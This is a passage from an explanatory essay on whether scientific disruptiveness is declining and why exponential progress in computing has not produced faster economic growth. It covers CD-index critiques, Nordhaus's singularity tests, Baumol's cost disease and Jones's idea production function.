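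### The original authors' reply

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) accept that the histograms were wrong but defend the finding. They deliberately kept works without references because some founding papers have none. Examples include Dennis Gabor's paper on holography and the 1935 paper by Einstein and two colleagues that led to the idea of quantum entanglement.

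They also criticise SciSciNet, which has about three times as many works without references as their own data. Much of the excess consists of editorials, obituaries, reviews and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Such material fell from 40 to 8 per cent of the critics' sample between 1945 and 2010, which could by itself make works without references rarer. Web of Science included 48 of the 100 papers the critics checked by hand, and had recorded references for 45 of those. Fang and Evans (2025) find a similar contrast in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*. Only 10.2 per cent of the papers in their Web of Science data have no references, while in their main data the share ranges from 37.1 per cent in materials science to 79.3 per cent in the arts.

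To answer their critics, Park and colleagues repeated their analysis on SciSciNet, excluding works that list no references, and found that the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. They also applied the critics' regression, which controls for missing reference lists, to their original data. The disruption score fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. The decline for papers is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131.

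Both sides also used a shuffling test, which reassigns citations at random but keeps each paper's number of references and citations. Holst and colleagues found almost the same decline in the shuffled data as in the real data, and concluded that citation behaviour did not contribute to the decline. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling leaves R largely unchanged, so the two trends were bound to look alike. When they removed R from the formula, the trend was flat in the shuffled data but still fell in the real data.

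The reply makes it hard to believe that missing reference lists explain the whole decline, but it does not justify the 90 per cent figure. A rise of 0.082 would take a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile, so most papers have scores in a narrow range, and a small shift looks large when expressed in percentiles. In a sample of 22 million papers, even a trivial change would be statistically significant. Leaving out works with no recorded references also does not correct for older works that have lost only some of theirs. In the example above, losing one of two references doubled the score.

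*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critics had softened their title since the preprint, changing the claim that artefacts "are the hidden drivers" of the decline to the claim that they "can partially drive" it. In a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, Vincent Ginis nevertheless said that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. He added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

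The two groups still disagree about the data. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the critics say they have reconstructed the Web of Science analysis, and Funk says they did it improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the licence does not allow the original authors to share the data. Curry and Waltman blame this reliance on proprietary data for much of the confusion in *Disruption eruption* (2026). In October, Curry wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* (2026) that the dispute was "not yet fully resolved" but saw signs of a possible compromise.

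### Longer reference lists and missing patents

Other critics argue that the index would drift downwards even with perfect records. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, attribute this drift to the growth of the literature. As more papers appear and cite more references, a later paper becomes more likely to cite at least one of a work's predecessors. That raises B and R, and the score falls towards zero or below. After adjusting for this, they found almost no trend between 1995 and 2015, and perhaps a rise after 2005. Wu and colleagues object that this period begins after the steepest part of the decline.

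*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) challenges the 2023 result for patents. The data on American patents start in 1976, so a patent from 1980 appears to have few predecessors because most of them are too old to be included. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the published version, adding the older references and patent applications made the decline smaller, and the number of highly disruptive patents recovered after 2008, especially in information technology.

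### The 2026 inventory

Wu and colleagues list 105 studies and say the "large majority" report a decline. The summary names eight exceptions. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the inventory's five authors, and it had not passed peer review when Sobkowicz discussed it in September 2026.

The studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because most apply the CD index or a close relative to a few large databases. Twenty use Microsoft Academic Graph, and seven more use SciSciNet, a derivative of it that Park and colleagues consider badly flawed. If older records in a shared source lack references, every study that uses the source has the same problem. The inventory even lists the critique by Holst and colleagues as support, because their regressions still contain a significant downward trend. Some entries are quite indirect, such as a study of breast cancer research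 which found that the hundred most disruptive papers had a median publication year of 1977.

A smaller group of studies measures disruption without using citations. Researchers have measured how far new car models, mobile phones, Japanese woodblock prints and recordings of Brazilian forró music depart from earlier ones, and all report declines. Others have counted how often rivals displace an industry's leading firms, which happened increasingly often from 1970 until the late 1990s, then much less often after 2000. Displacement therefore rose for most of the first thirty years, while the CD index fell. All of these studies show a fall in disruption at some point, but the timing differs.

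Wu and colleagues also argue that an error in the data would produce a decline everywhere, whereas papers in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI became more disruptive. But the suspected error mostly affects old records, so it would have little effect on young fields and recent years. AI is also not a clear exception, because another study in the inventory finds that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades.

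### Patent texts, crowded fields and Nobel prizes

Researchers can also check for a decline without relying on reference lists by analyzing the wording of patents. The text-based ratings by Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues rise and fall in waves instead of declining steadily. Wu and colleagues report a similar pattern from 1980 to 2017, when a text-based breakthrough measure rose and fell with the economy while the CD index fell steadily. But another text-based study found that the average patent's disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. That study tracks how quickly a patent's vocabulary is spreading, which is closer to fashion in technical language than to later influence.

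The CD index and the text method do agree on individual patents. The 37 landmark patents since 1980 that Kelly and his co-authors identified have an average CD score of 0.270, more than twice the average patent's. The index can therefore be informative about which inventions mattered and still give a misleading trend, because errors that barely affect a comparison between two patents of the same age can add up over decades.

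Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 and found that the most-cited papers stay at the top for longer in large fields. As fields grew, the share of new papers that counted as disruptive fell from about 49 to 13 per cent. Chu and Evans think this happens because researchers can read only a small share of the papers in a large field, so they rely on famous ones and may overlook good new ideas. This explanation differs from the burden of knowledge, which makes new ideas harder to produce.

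Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, used scientists' judgments instead of citations or text. For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, they asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and say which was more important. Physicists tended to prefer discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s over later ones. In chemistry and medicine, the ratings were roughly level or rose slightly. Collison and Nielsen concluded that the best discoveries were not becoming more important even though science had far more people and money. The comparison does not measure how many great discoveries there are, since the number of prizes hardly changes from year to year. It also favors older discoveries, because scientists have had longer to build on them and learned to admire them as students.

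The clearest point of agreement is that important new work has not grown in proportion to research, but none of the measures establishes that the amount of such work has fallen.

### A smaller share of a larger literature

The 2023 paper reported that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same while the average disruption score fell. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, likewise describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. A study of 41 million papers found that the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers was stable.

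Growth in the literature is enough to sharply reduce the share of papers that are highly disruptive. Sobkowicz cites an estimate that the number of publications has grown by about 5 per cent a year since 1945, a rate that multiplies it by 24 in 65 years. If the number of highly disruptive papers stayed constant over that period, their share fell by 96 per cent. The share matters for judging the value of an average paper, but judging how fast science is advancing requires the number, as with Huebner's inventions.

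The CD index is a limited measure of progress because consolidation counts as the opposite of disruption, and consolidating work can be extremely valuable. Engineers who double a chip's density by refining an existing process will cite that process, and so will their successors. A long run of such refinements would score low, so a falling average is compatible with the narrow thesis.

A constant number of disruptive works is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that the rate at which new paradigms replace old ones doubles every decade. By that claim, the rate should have risen about 45-fold between 1965 and 2020. A highly disruptive paper is only a rough proxy for a new paradigm, and the scores for the early years may be too high, but the errors would have to be enormous to hide a 45-fold increase.

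## Why fast computing has not meant fast economic growth

The economy did not grow faster even though the chips it used improved exponentially for decades. Sustaining that improvement took more and more researchers. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gives 53 per cent a year as the rate at which computing became cheaper between 1940 and 2014. This figure fits his chart if it is the growth in computing per dollar, which means that a dollar bought nearly 50 trillion times as much computing in 2014 as in 1940. A 53 per cent yearly fall in price would have made computing about 10²⁴ times cheaper, which is more than the chart's scale covers.

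At that rate, the computing a dollar buys grows 70-fold in ten years, while American total factor productivity (TFP), at its 1947–2019 average of 1.3 per cent a year, rises by 14 per cent. TFP growth also weakened as computers spread. In the series Nordhaus uses, it was fastest in the 1950s, when few firms had a computer, and averaged 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14.

### The Solow paradox

In 1987, Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. American firms had been buying computers for more than thirty years by then, but productivity growth had been slow since the early 1970s.

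TFP growth in American business rose by about 1.3 percentage points in the revival that began in the mid-1990s. This seemed to resolve the paradox, because it suggested that firms had needed time to learn how to use computers. But growth fell back to its earlier rate after 2004, and in 2017 Nordhaus thought that Solow's remark held almost as well as it had three decades earlier.

If computing caused the whole revival, it added 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth for nine years, leaving TFP across the economy about 12 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The economy kept that gain when growth slowed, but this was a one-time rise in the level of productivity, and the broad thesis requires lasting growth.

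### A small share of the economy

A sector's direct contribution to economic growth is roughly its productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy. If a sector's productivity grows by 20 per cent a year and it makes up 5 per cent of the economy, it adds one percentage point to total growth. If it makes up only 1 per cent, it adds 0.2 points.

American makers of computers and electronics raised their TFP by 8 per cent a year between 1987 and 2014, far more than any other industry whose output statisticians measure well. But domestic production of computers and communications equipment shrank from 2.9 per cent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 per cent by 2014. If productivity in making both kinds of equipment grew by 8 per cent a year, their contribution to annual TFP growth fell from about 0.23 percentage points to 0.04. This is a rough estimate because the two industry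 definitions don't match exactly, but it suggests that the industry's shrinking share of output explains about 0.2 points of the 1.3-point fall in TFP growth after 2004.

Firms that buy computers benefit too, but most of that benefit does not count as TFP. When an airline buys better computers, statisticians record an increase in its capital. If they measure the improvement correctly, the airline's inputs and output both grow quickly, while its TFP grows at an ordinary pace. The gain appears in labour productivity instead, and its size depends on the share of the airline's costs spent on computing.

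These shares can be small even though computing grows much faster than other sectors, because they depend on spending, which is price multiplied by quantity. If the price of computing halves and people buy more, but less than twice as much, the sector's output grows while its share of the economy shrinks.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why spending can shift towards whatever improves most slowly. He based the idea partly on the performing arts, where a string quartet still needs four players and the same amount of time to perform a piece. Musicians would take other jobs if their wages didn't rise roughly in line with wages elsewhere, so the cost of a concert rises relative to the cost of manufactured goods. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

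The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) compares the average wage of a Starbucks barista in Washington, $17.47 an hour plus tips, with the average wage in India, two or three dollars an hour. American baristas earn more because they work in a productive economy, where customers can pay more and other employers compete for workers, not because they pour coffee six times faster. Machines can already pour coffee, but baristas keep their jobs partly because customers like being served by a person.

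Whether Baumol's cost disease slows growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, a good that becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another gains only about 0.5 per cent in relative quantity, so its share of spending falls. Its share would rise if the elasticity were above one.

Suppose people spend half their money on a product whose productivity grows by 10 per cent a year and the other half on a service whose productivity never changes. In Nordhaus's version of Baumol's model, the ratio of spending on the product to spending on the service changes each year by 10 per cent × (elasticity − 1). The table shows the results for elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5.

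| Year | Product's share of spending (0.5) | Total growth, % a year (0.5) | Product's share of spending (1.5) | Total growth, % a year (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 27% | 2.7 | 73% | 7.3 |
| 40 | 12% | 1.2 | 88% | 8.8 |
| 60 | 5% | 0.5 | 95% | 9.5 |

At the lower elasticity, total growth falls by nine-tenths even though progress in the product never slows. At the higher elasticity, growth rises, but it can never exceed the faster sector's 10 per cent. Nordhaus calls this favourable case "Baumol's cost euphoria".

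To find out which case applies, he compared changes in price and spending for up to 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Americans tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on categories whose relative prices fell, as the cost disease predicts, but this lowered consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information products such as telecommunications and internet access were a partial exception, because their combined share of spending rose while their prices fell overall. The cost disease therefore exists, but over this period it was too mild to explain much of the gap between progress in computing and economic growth.

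### Bottlenecks

Elasticity also matters inside firms, because producing anything involves many tasks. Around 1900, mechanical calculators replaced "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. But adding faster does not help much if clerks still need all day to collect the figures. Collecting the figures is then a bottleneck, a task that improves slowly and that the other tasks cannot replace.

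Economists often model this with a formula in which X is the output of the fast-improving tasks and Z is the output of all the others. Both start at 1. The fast tasks begin with a share s of total spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution:

Y = [s × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ equals −1. With a share of 20 per cent, the formula becomes:

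Y = 1 / (0.2/X + 0.8/Z)

At the start, Y is 1/(0.2 + 0.8), or 1. If X rises tenfold and Z stays the same, Y is 1/(0.02 + 0.8), or 1.22. However large X becomes, 0.2/X stays above zero, so Y stays below 1/0.8, or 1.25. Even unlimited productivity in a fifth of the economy would therefore raise total output by at most 25 per cent. Computer engineers use the same equation, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

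The table shows how much this result depends on the elasticity. In each case, the fast tasks start with 20 per cent of spending and Z does not change.

| Output of the fast tasks | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Total output, elasticity 1 | Total output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Rises 10-fold | 1.22 | 1.58 | 2.05 |
| Rises 100-fold | 1.25 | 2.51 | 7.84 |
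| Rises without limit | 1.25 | no limit | no limit |

The first doubling has a similar effect in all three columns, so a forecaster who saw only the early stages of an improvement could not easily tell whether a bottleneck lay ahead. The Baumol effect also appears at an elasticity of 0.5. After the tenfold rise, the fast tasks account for only 2.4 per cent of spending (0.02/0.82), so further progress in them adds little to total output.

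The 25 per cent limit applies only if output in the other tasks stays the same. If the fast tasks employed a fifth of all workers and other resources, and all of these moved to the remaining tasks, output there could also rise by 25 per cent. Total output would then increase by up to 56 per cent (1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56). Spread over twenty years, that would add about 2.2 per cent a year, a large but temporary gain.

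The limit also depends on the share of tasks that computers can do. At the same elasticity, and if no workers move, unlimited productivity in half the economy would double output, and unlimited productivity in nine-tenths of it would raise output tenfold. If computers could do every task, human labor would no longer limit output. In Nordhaus's example, reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but reducing it from one to none removes the limit.

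The elasticity of 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody has a reliable estimate for the economy's tasks as a whole. The economist Charles Jones, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, writes that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." His claim is plausible for the past, when computers could not cook a meal or lay bricks, but we can't infer from it which tasks will remain hard to improve.

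### Is twice the computing twice as useful?

A fourth possibility is that each unit of computing has become much less useful as computing has become cheaper. Transistor counts don't measure how useful a computer is to its owner. For example, a word processor that responds in a hundredth of a second is hardly better than one that responds in a tenth of a second.

Firms' spending provides some evidence of how well extra computing keeps its value. If it kept most of its value, firms would respond to cheaper computers by buying so many more that their total spending on them rose. Nordhaus estimates that American firms' elasticity of substitution between computers and other kinds of capital was 1.33 in 1965–89, 1.05 in 1989–2000 and 0.60 in 2000–15. At 1.33, halving the relative price of computers makes firms buy about 2.5 times as many, so spending on them rises by a quarter. At 0.60, firms buy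 only about 1.5 times as many, and spending falls by a quarter.

This fits the idea that the most valuable uses came first, but there are other explanations. Firms that share machines through cloud computing need fewer of them. Demand for software remained elastic after 2000, with an elasticity of 1.25, so firms may have shifted spending from machines to software. The evidence also comes from before AI created a new use for very large amounts of computing.

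Photography shows the same pattern among consumers. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, estimated that the number of photographs people took rose twentyfold as cameras moved into phones. Nordhaus crudely estimated that the extra pictures were worth about $25 billion a year in 2015, roughly a tenth of what Americans spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access. The benefit was real, but each extra photograph was clearly worth much less than the ones people had paid to develop.

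None of the four explanations requires progress in computing to have slowed, so the narrow thesis can be true even if the broad one is false. Kurzweil expects information technology to absorb the rest of the economy. If that were happening, information capital would account for a growing share of production, which economists can check.

### Nordhaus's singularity tests

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity." Nordhaus thinks these two predictions conflict, and he built a model to show why.

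In the model, labour and information capital produce output, and the quality of the capital improves by a constant percentage h each year. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth in output per person falls towards zero. If it is above one, capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, and output becomes proportional to capital. The growth rate is then:

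growth = h + (share of output saved) × (output per unit of capital)

Output per unit of capital grows at the rate h. If h is 10 per cent, the second term doubles about every seven years, so growth keeps accelerating. Output stays finite at every date, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, whereas hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a finite date.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with h at 10 per cent, an elasticity of 1.25 and a constant labour force. The economy looked fairly normal for decades, but after about 70 years growth exceeded the range of his chart. Wages eventually tripled each year, although workers received almost none of the total income. Because growth could look normal for so long, Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year. He applied six tests to American data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015.

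| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Estimates lie on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was much slower after 1970 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
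| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It grew, mainly through software and research | Passed |
| Industries outside information technology show hidden gains | Their TFP did not accelerate in general | Failed |

The sixth test addresses measurement error. If statisticians underestimated how much computers had improved, they would also underestimate the inputs of airlines, retailers and other users. Those industries would then appear to have unusually fast TFP growth.

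Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results and concluded that the singularity "is not near". In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to become equally dominant.

The two tests that were passed provide only weak evidence. Nordhaus counts all income that does not go to employees as capital's share, including housing rent and the earnings of the self-employed, so the share can rise for reasons unrelated to computers. Information capital includes research and entertainment as well as software, and the share of computers and other information-processing equipment fell in the latest period.

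The projected dates are even weaker evidence, because extending a trend in a straight line assumes that it will not accelerate, and acceleration is what the tests are supposed to detect. In Nordhaus's own simulation, extrapolating from the early decades would have failed to predict what followed. The failed productivity test is stronger evidence about the period it covers, because it shows that no general acceleration had begun by 2014.

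The most important test may also be less decisive than Nordhaus thought. He estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for 1948–2014 at 1.08 if technology improves both equally, but at 0.66 if it can favour one over the other. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which output becomes infinite at a finite date, without assuming an elasticity above one. Capital produces data, which in turn makes capital more productive. This is only a theoretical possibility, but it means that a low elasticity today would not rule out explosive growth.

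### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of the six tests every month and adds other indicators, such as interest rates and energy use. In July 2026, the Lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. It found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

| Nordhaus's sign | The Lab's indicator | Rating, July 2026 |
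|---|---|---|
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth | Neutral |
| Rising productivity growth | Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Rising capital share | Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Rising share of information capital | Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Rising share of information capital | Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| Rising share of information capital | Information-processing equipment as a share of equipment | Mild |

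The pattern is much the same as the one Nordhaus found, except that information-processing equipment has recovered to a share of business equipment last seen in the early 2000s. The earlier decline in that share had suggested that computing was becoming less useful.

The Lab estimates where each indicator stood in 2010 and simulates how far it might have drifted by chance since then. It calls the evidence strong if the actual figure is in the top 5 per cent of the simulations, and mild if it is in the next 15 per cent. An indicator can therefore be rated strong without having accelerated, if it rose steadily before AI spread and then kept its gains. The Lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical trends. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve indicators would probably rate as mild or strong. Six do, but several of those measure similar things.

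Some ratings are also borderline. Another version of the tracker from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab labels real interest rates neutral and the July version labels them mild, but both describe them in the same words.

The Lab dropped the test of capital relative to output because it might give the wrong result. Once machines can run production without people, each machine may produce more and more, which would lower the ratio of capital to output. The ratio also falls in Nordhaus's equation when capital is not adjusted for quality, because output per unit of capital keeps rising. One of his three failed tests is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it seemed.

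The productivity test matters most for the broad thesis, and a neutral rating on it means that fast progress in AI has not yet clearly shifted growth from its trend. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income. If capital's share kept rising but growth did not speed up, only the prediction about labour's share would be met.

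### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil argues that economists miscount the gains. In a passage from *The Singularity Is Nearer* that FAI quotes, he recalls the IBM 7094 computer he used as a student. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought it in 1963 for $3.1 million, or about $30 million in 2023 prices, and the full amount counted toward GDP. A modern smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP.

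The complaint has some basis, since as late as 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not explicitly adjust for improvements in mobile phone quality. But valuing a phone by its computing power gives absurd results. At the 1963 price of computing, a phone 100,000 times as powerful as the IBM machine would be worth $3 trillion, and ten would be worth roughly what the United States produces in a year. Since nobody values a phone anywhere near that highly, the value of each unit of computing must have fallen almost as fast as its price. FAI's essay also describes this fall in value as a more natural explanation than hidden growth.

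Consumer purchases of information technology make up about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Official figures may understate productivity growth in this technology, but Nordhaus considers 10 percentage points a year an upper bound. An error that large would make measured economic growth about 0.25 percentage points a year too low. (His draft gives 0.025, an arithmetical slip.) This calculation excludes free digital services, but even generous estimates of their value account for less than a third of the gap left by the slowdown after 2004.

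Kurzweil's reply also undermines the hope that growth from advanced AI will cover the cost of public pensions and health care. FAI quotes the economist Arnold Kling, who wrote more than two decades ago that economic growth would make these costs seem trivial by the middle of the century. But governments pay pensions by taxing income and spending, and they cannot tax the enjoyment people get from a free app or a better phone. As FAI points out, if the benefits of AI also stay outside GDP, they will not help governments meet these costs, however much they improve people's lives.

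## How growth models reconcile harder research with past acceleration

Nordhaus looked for acceleration in recent American data and mostly found none. But growth did accelerate over the past ten thousand years, from almost nothing to several per cent a year. A theory of growth has to fit both facts, and also the finding that each further percentage gain takes more researchers.

*What if we could automate invention?*, an article in the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, describes a simple case in which each step forward takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the step before, and the number of inventors doubles every century. Each step then takes a century, so progress is steady even though invention keeps getting harder. If the number of inventors stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the last.

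### The idea production function

Economists generalise this case with an equation called the idea production function:

new ideas per year = θ × S^λ × A^φ

S is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and θ is a constant. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually measure A by total factor productivity (TFP).

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers increases the output of ideas. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.75, they produce only 1.68 times as many, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work.

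The exponent φ (phi) determines how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Existing ideas can help, as the microscope helped biologists, or hinder, if researchers have already found the easiest ones. The table shows what happens when the number of researchers stays constant.

| Value of φ | Effect of existing ideas | Path of technology with constant research |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Help very strongly | Hyperbolic |
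| 1 | Help just enough to sustain percentage growth | Exponential |
| Between 0 and 1 | Help, but less than that | Bigger gains each year, falling percentage growth |
| 0 | Neither help nor hinder | Linear |
| Below 0 | Hinder | Smaller gains each year |

In Kurzweil's basic model of computing, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, which corresponds to a φ of 1. The linear growth Philippon finds in American TFP would match a φ of 0 if the number of researchers had been constant. Since that number has risen enormously, linear growth implies that φ is below 0.

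### Steady growth from harder research

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year, the top grows by λ × n per cent. If technology grows by g per cent a year, the bottom grows by (1 − φ) × g per cent. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

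g = λ × n / (1 − φ)

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who worked with Bloom on research productivity, has developed this approach since the 1990s. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts φ at about −2 for the American economy if λ is 1. With the number of researchers growing by 3 per cent a year, technology grows by 3/(1 + 2), or 1 per cent a year.

At that pace, technology doubles in about 70 years while the number of researchers rises eightfold. Research productivity therefore falls to an eighth of its starting level, but technology still grows by 1 per cent a year throughout.

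If the number of researchers then stopped growing, they would still find new ideas, but technology's growth rate would halve within 33 years. Progress in computer chips would slow even sooner. Jones puts φ at about 0.8 for transistor density, so research effort has to grow only a fifth as fast as density. But density grew by 35 per cent a year, so if research effort had stopped growing, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to four in about 14 years. The narrow thesis therefore depends on growing research effort too.

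Economists call growth semi-endogenous when φ is below 1. The model explains the research that produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which most such models take as given. Doubling the share of people who do research raises growth only temporarily. Jones calculates that if it raised technology growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, half of the increase would disappear in 14 years with φ at −2, but in 203 years with φ at 0.8.

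### How much of past growth was temporary?

Because everyone can use the same idea, average income depends on the total number of ideas, which depends on the total number of researchers. The formula applies to the whole group of countries that share ideas, so a small country can grow quickly by using foreign inventions.

The share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. Jones uses this limit to separate temporary from lasting sources of growth in American income per person, which has risen by about 2 per cent a year since the 1950s.

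| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | No, people cannot study all their lives |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | No, the share has a ceiling |
| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 | No, it ends when nothing is misused |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 | No, the share has a ceiling |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Yes, as long as population grows |

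Schooling increased by almost a year per decade during the twentieth century, and each extra year raised output per worker by roughly 5 per cent. Attainment has since levelled off. The figure for better use of workers, which Jones treats as a rough guess, mainly reflects falling discrimination, which let more women and black Americans enter jobs that suited their talents.

If the temporary sources ran out and population kept growing by 1 per cent a year, income per person would grow by only 0.3 per cent a year. This figure depends on Jones's assumption that doubling the number of researchers eventually raises income by about 26 per cent. Migration studies he cites find a much stronger effect, which would put lasting growth at around 1 per cent a year. But these studies compare regions, and some of a region's gains may come at the expense of others.

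The temporary sources could also last for decades. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work full-time in research. Jones calculates that if development in countries such as China and India tripled that number, incomes would eventually be 44 per cent higher. Women still made up less than 12 per cent of American inventors in 2016, so they are another large source of potential researchers.

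In the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, growth in the number of researchers has already slowed, from 4.1 per cent a year in 1981–2003 to 2.8 per cent in 2003–18. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, these rates would sustain technological growth of about 1.4 and 0.9 per cent a year. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but some Chinese research may be helping China catch up rather than advancing the frontier.

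### When the population shrinks

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines what would happen to innovation if the world's population declined. A population stays constant when women have slightly more than two children on average. In the United Nations figures for 2015–20, the average was 1.7 in high-income countries and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

The table applies his equations to the earlier example, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. Technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 per cent a year. Growth rates are in brackets.

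| Years | Researchers grow 3% a year | Researchers stay constant | Researchers decline 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (1.0%) | 1.00 (1.0%) | 1.00 (1.0%) |
| 50 | 1.65 (1.0%) | 1.36 (0.40%) | 1.30 (0.28%) |
| 100 | 2.72 (1.0%) | 1.59 (0.25%) | 1.43 (0.13%) |
| 200 | 7.39 (1.0%) | 1.91 (0.14%) | 1.53 (0.04%) |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 1.59 (0%) |

Technology would improve forever with a constant number of researchers, though ever more slowly, but with a shrinking number it could never exceed 1.59 times its starting level. Jones calls this second outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero. Growth would end even if φ were 1, although technology would first rise to 2.72 times its starting level.

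Jones says technology would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its limit, depending on the exponents. His equation gives those figures if the population declines by 0.5 per cent a year. If it declines by 1 per cent a year, the rate he uses to calculate the limit itself, technology would get halfway in only about 49 to 73 years. Jones also notes that groups with high birth rates could become a larger share of the population, which might eventually make it grow again.

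### More people, more ideas, more food

The same equation can explain why growth once accelerated. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines it with Thomas Malthus's theory that technology limits population. When a better crop or plough raised output, the population grew until there was so little land per person that income fell back to its old level. The larger population then produced more ideas, which fed still more people.

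In Kremer's simplest version, λ and φ are both 1, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Because population grows with technology, the population growth rate is also proportional to population, which makes population growth hyperbolic. Using estimates from one million BC to 1990, Kremer finds that each additional billion people raised annual population growth by about 0.52 percentage points. The table compares this relationship with his data.

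| Start of period | Population (millions) | Actual growth, % a year | Growth implied by the rule, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The Black Death explains the fall after 1300. By 1980, growth was declining although the population was larger than ever. Three electrical engineers who extrapolated a similar pattern in 1960 concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

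Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. By 1500, the Old World, which had the most land, also had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania, where people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If land area had no effect, the chance of exactly this order would be 1 in 120.

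The order gives the model some support, but large landmasses may also have had more useful plants and animals. The numbers fit less well. To match the Old World's population density, Kremer needs feedback about six times as strong as his rule implies. The model then predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimate of 0.36.

### Acceleration while ideas get harder to find

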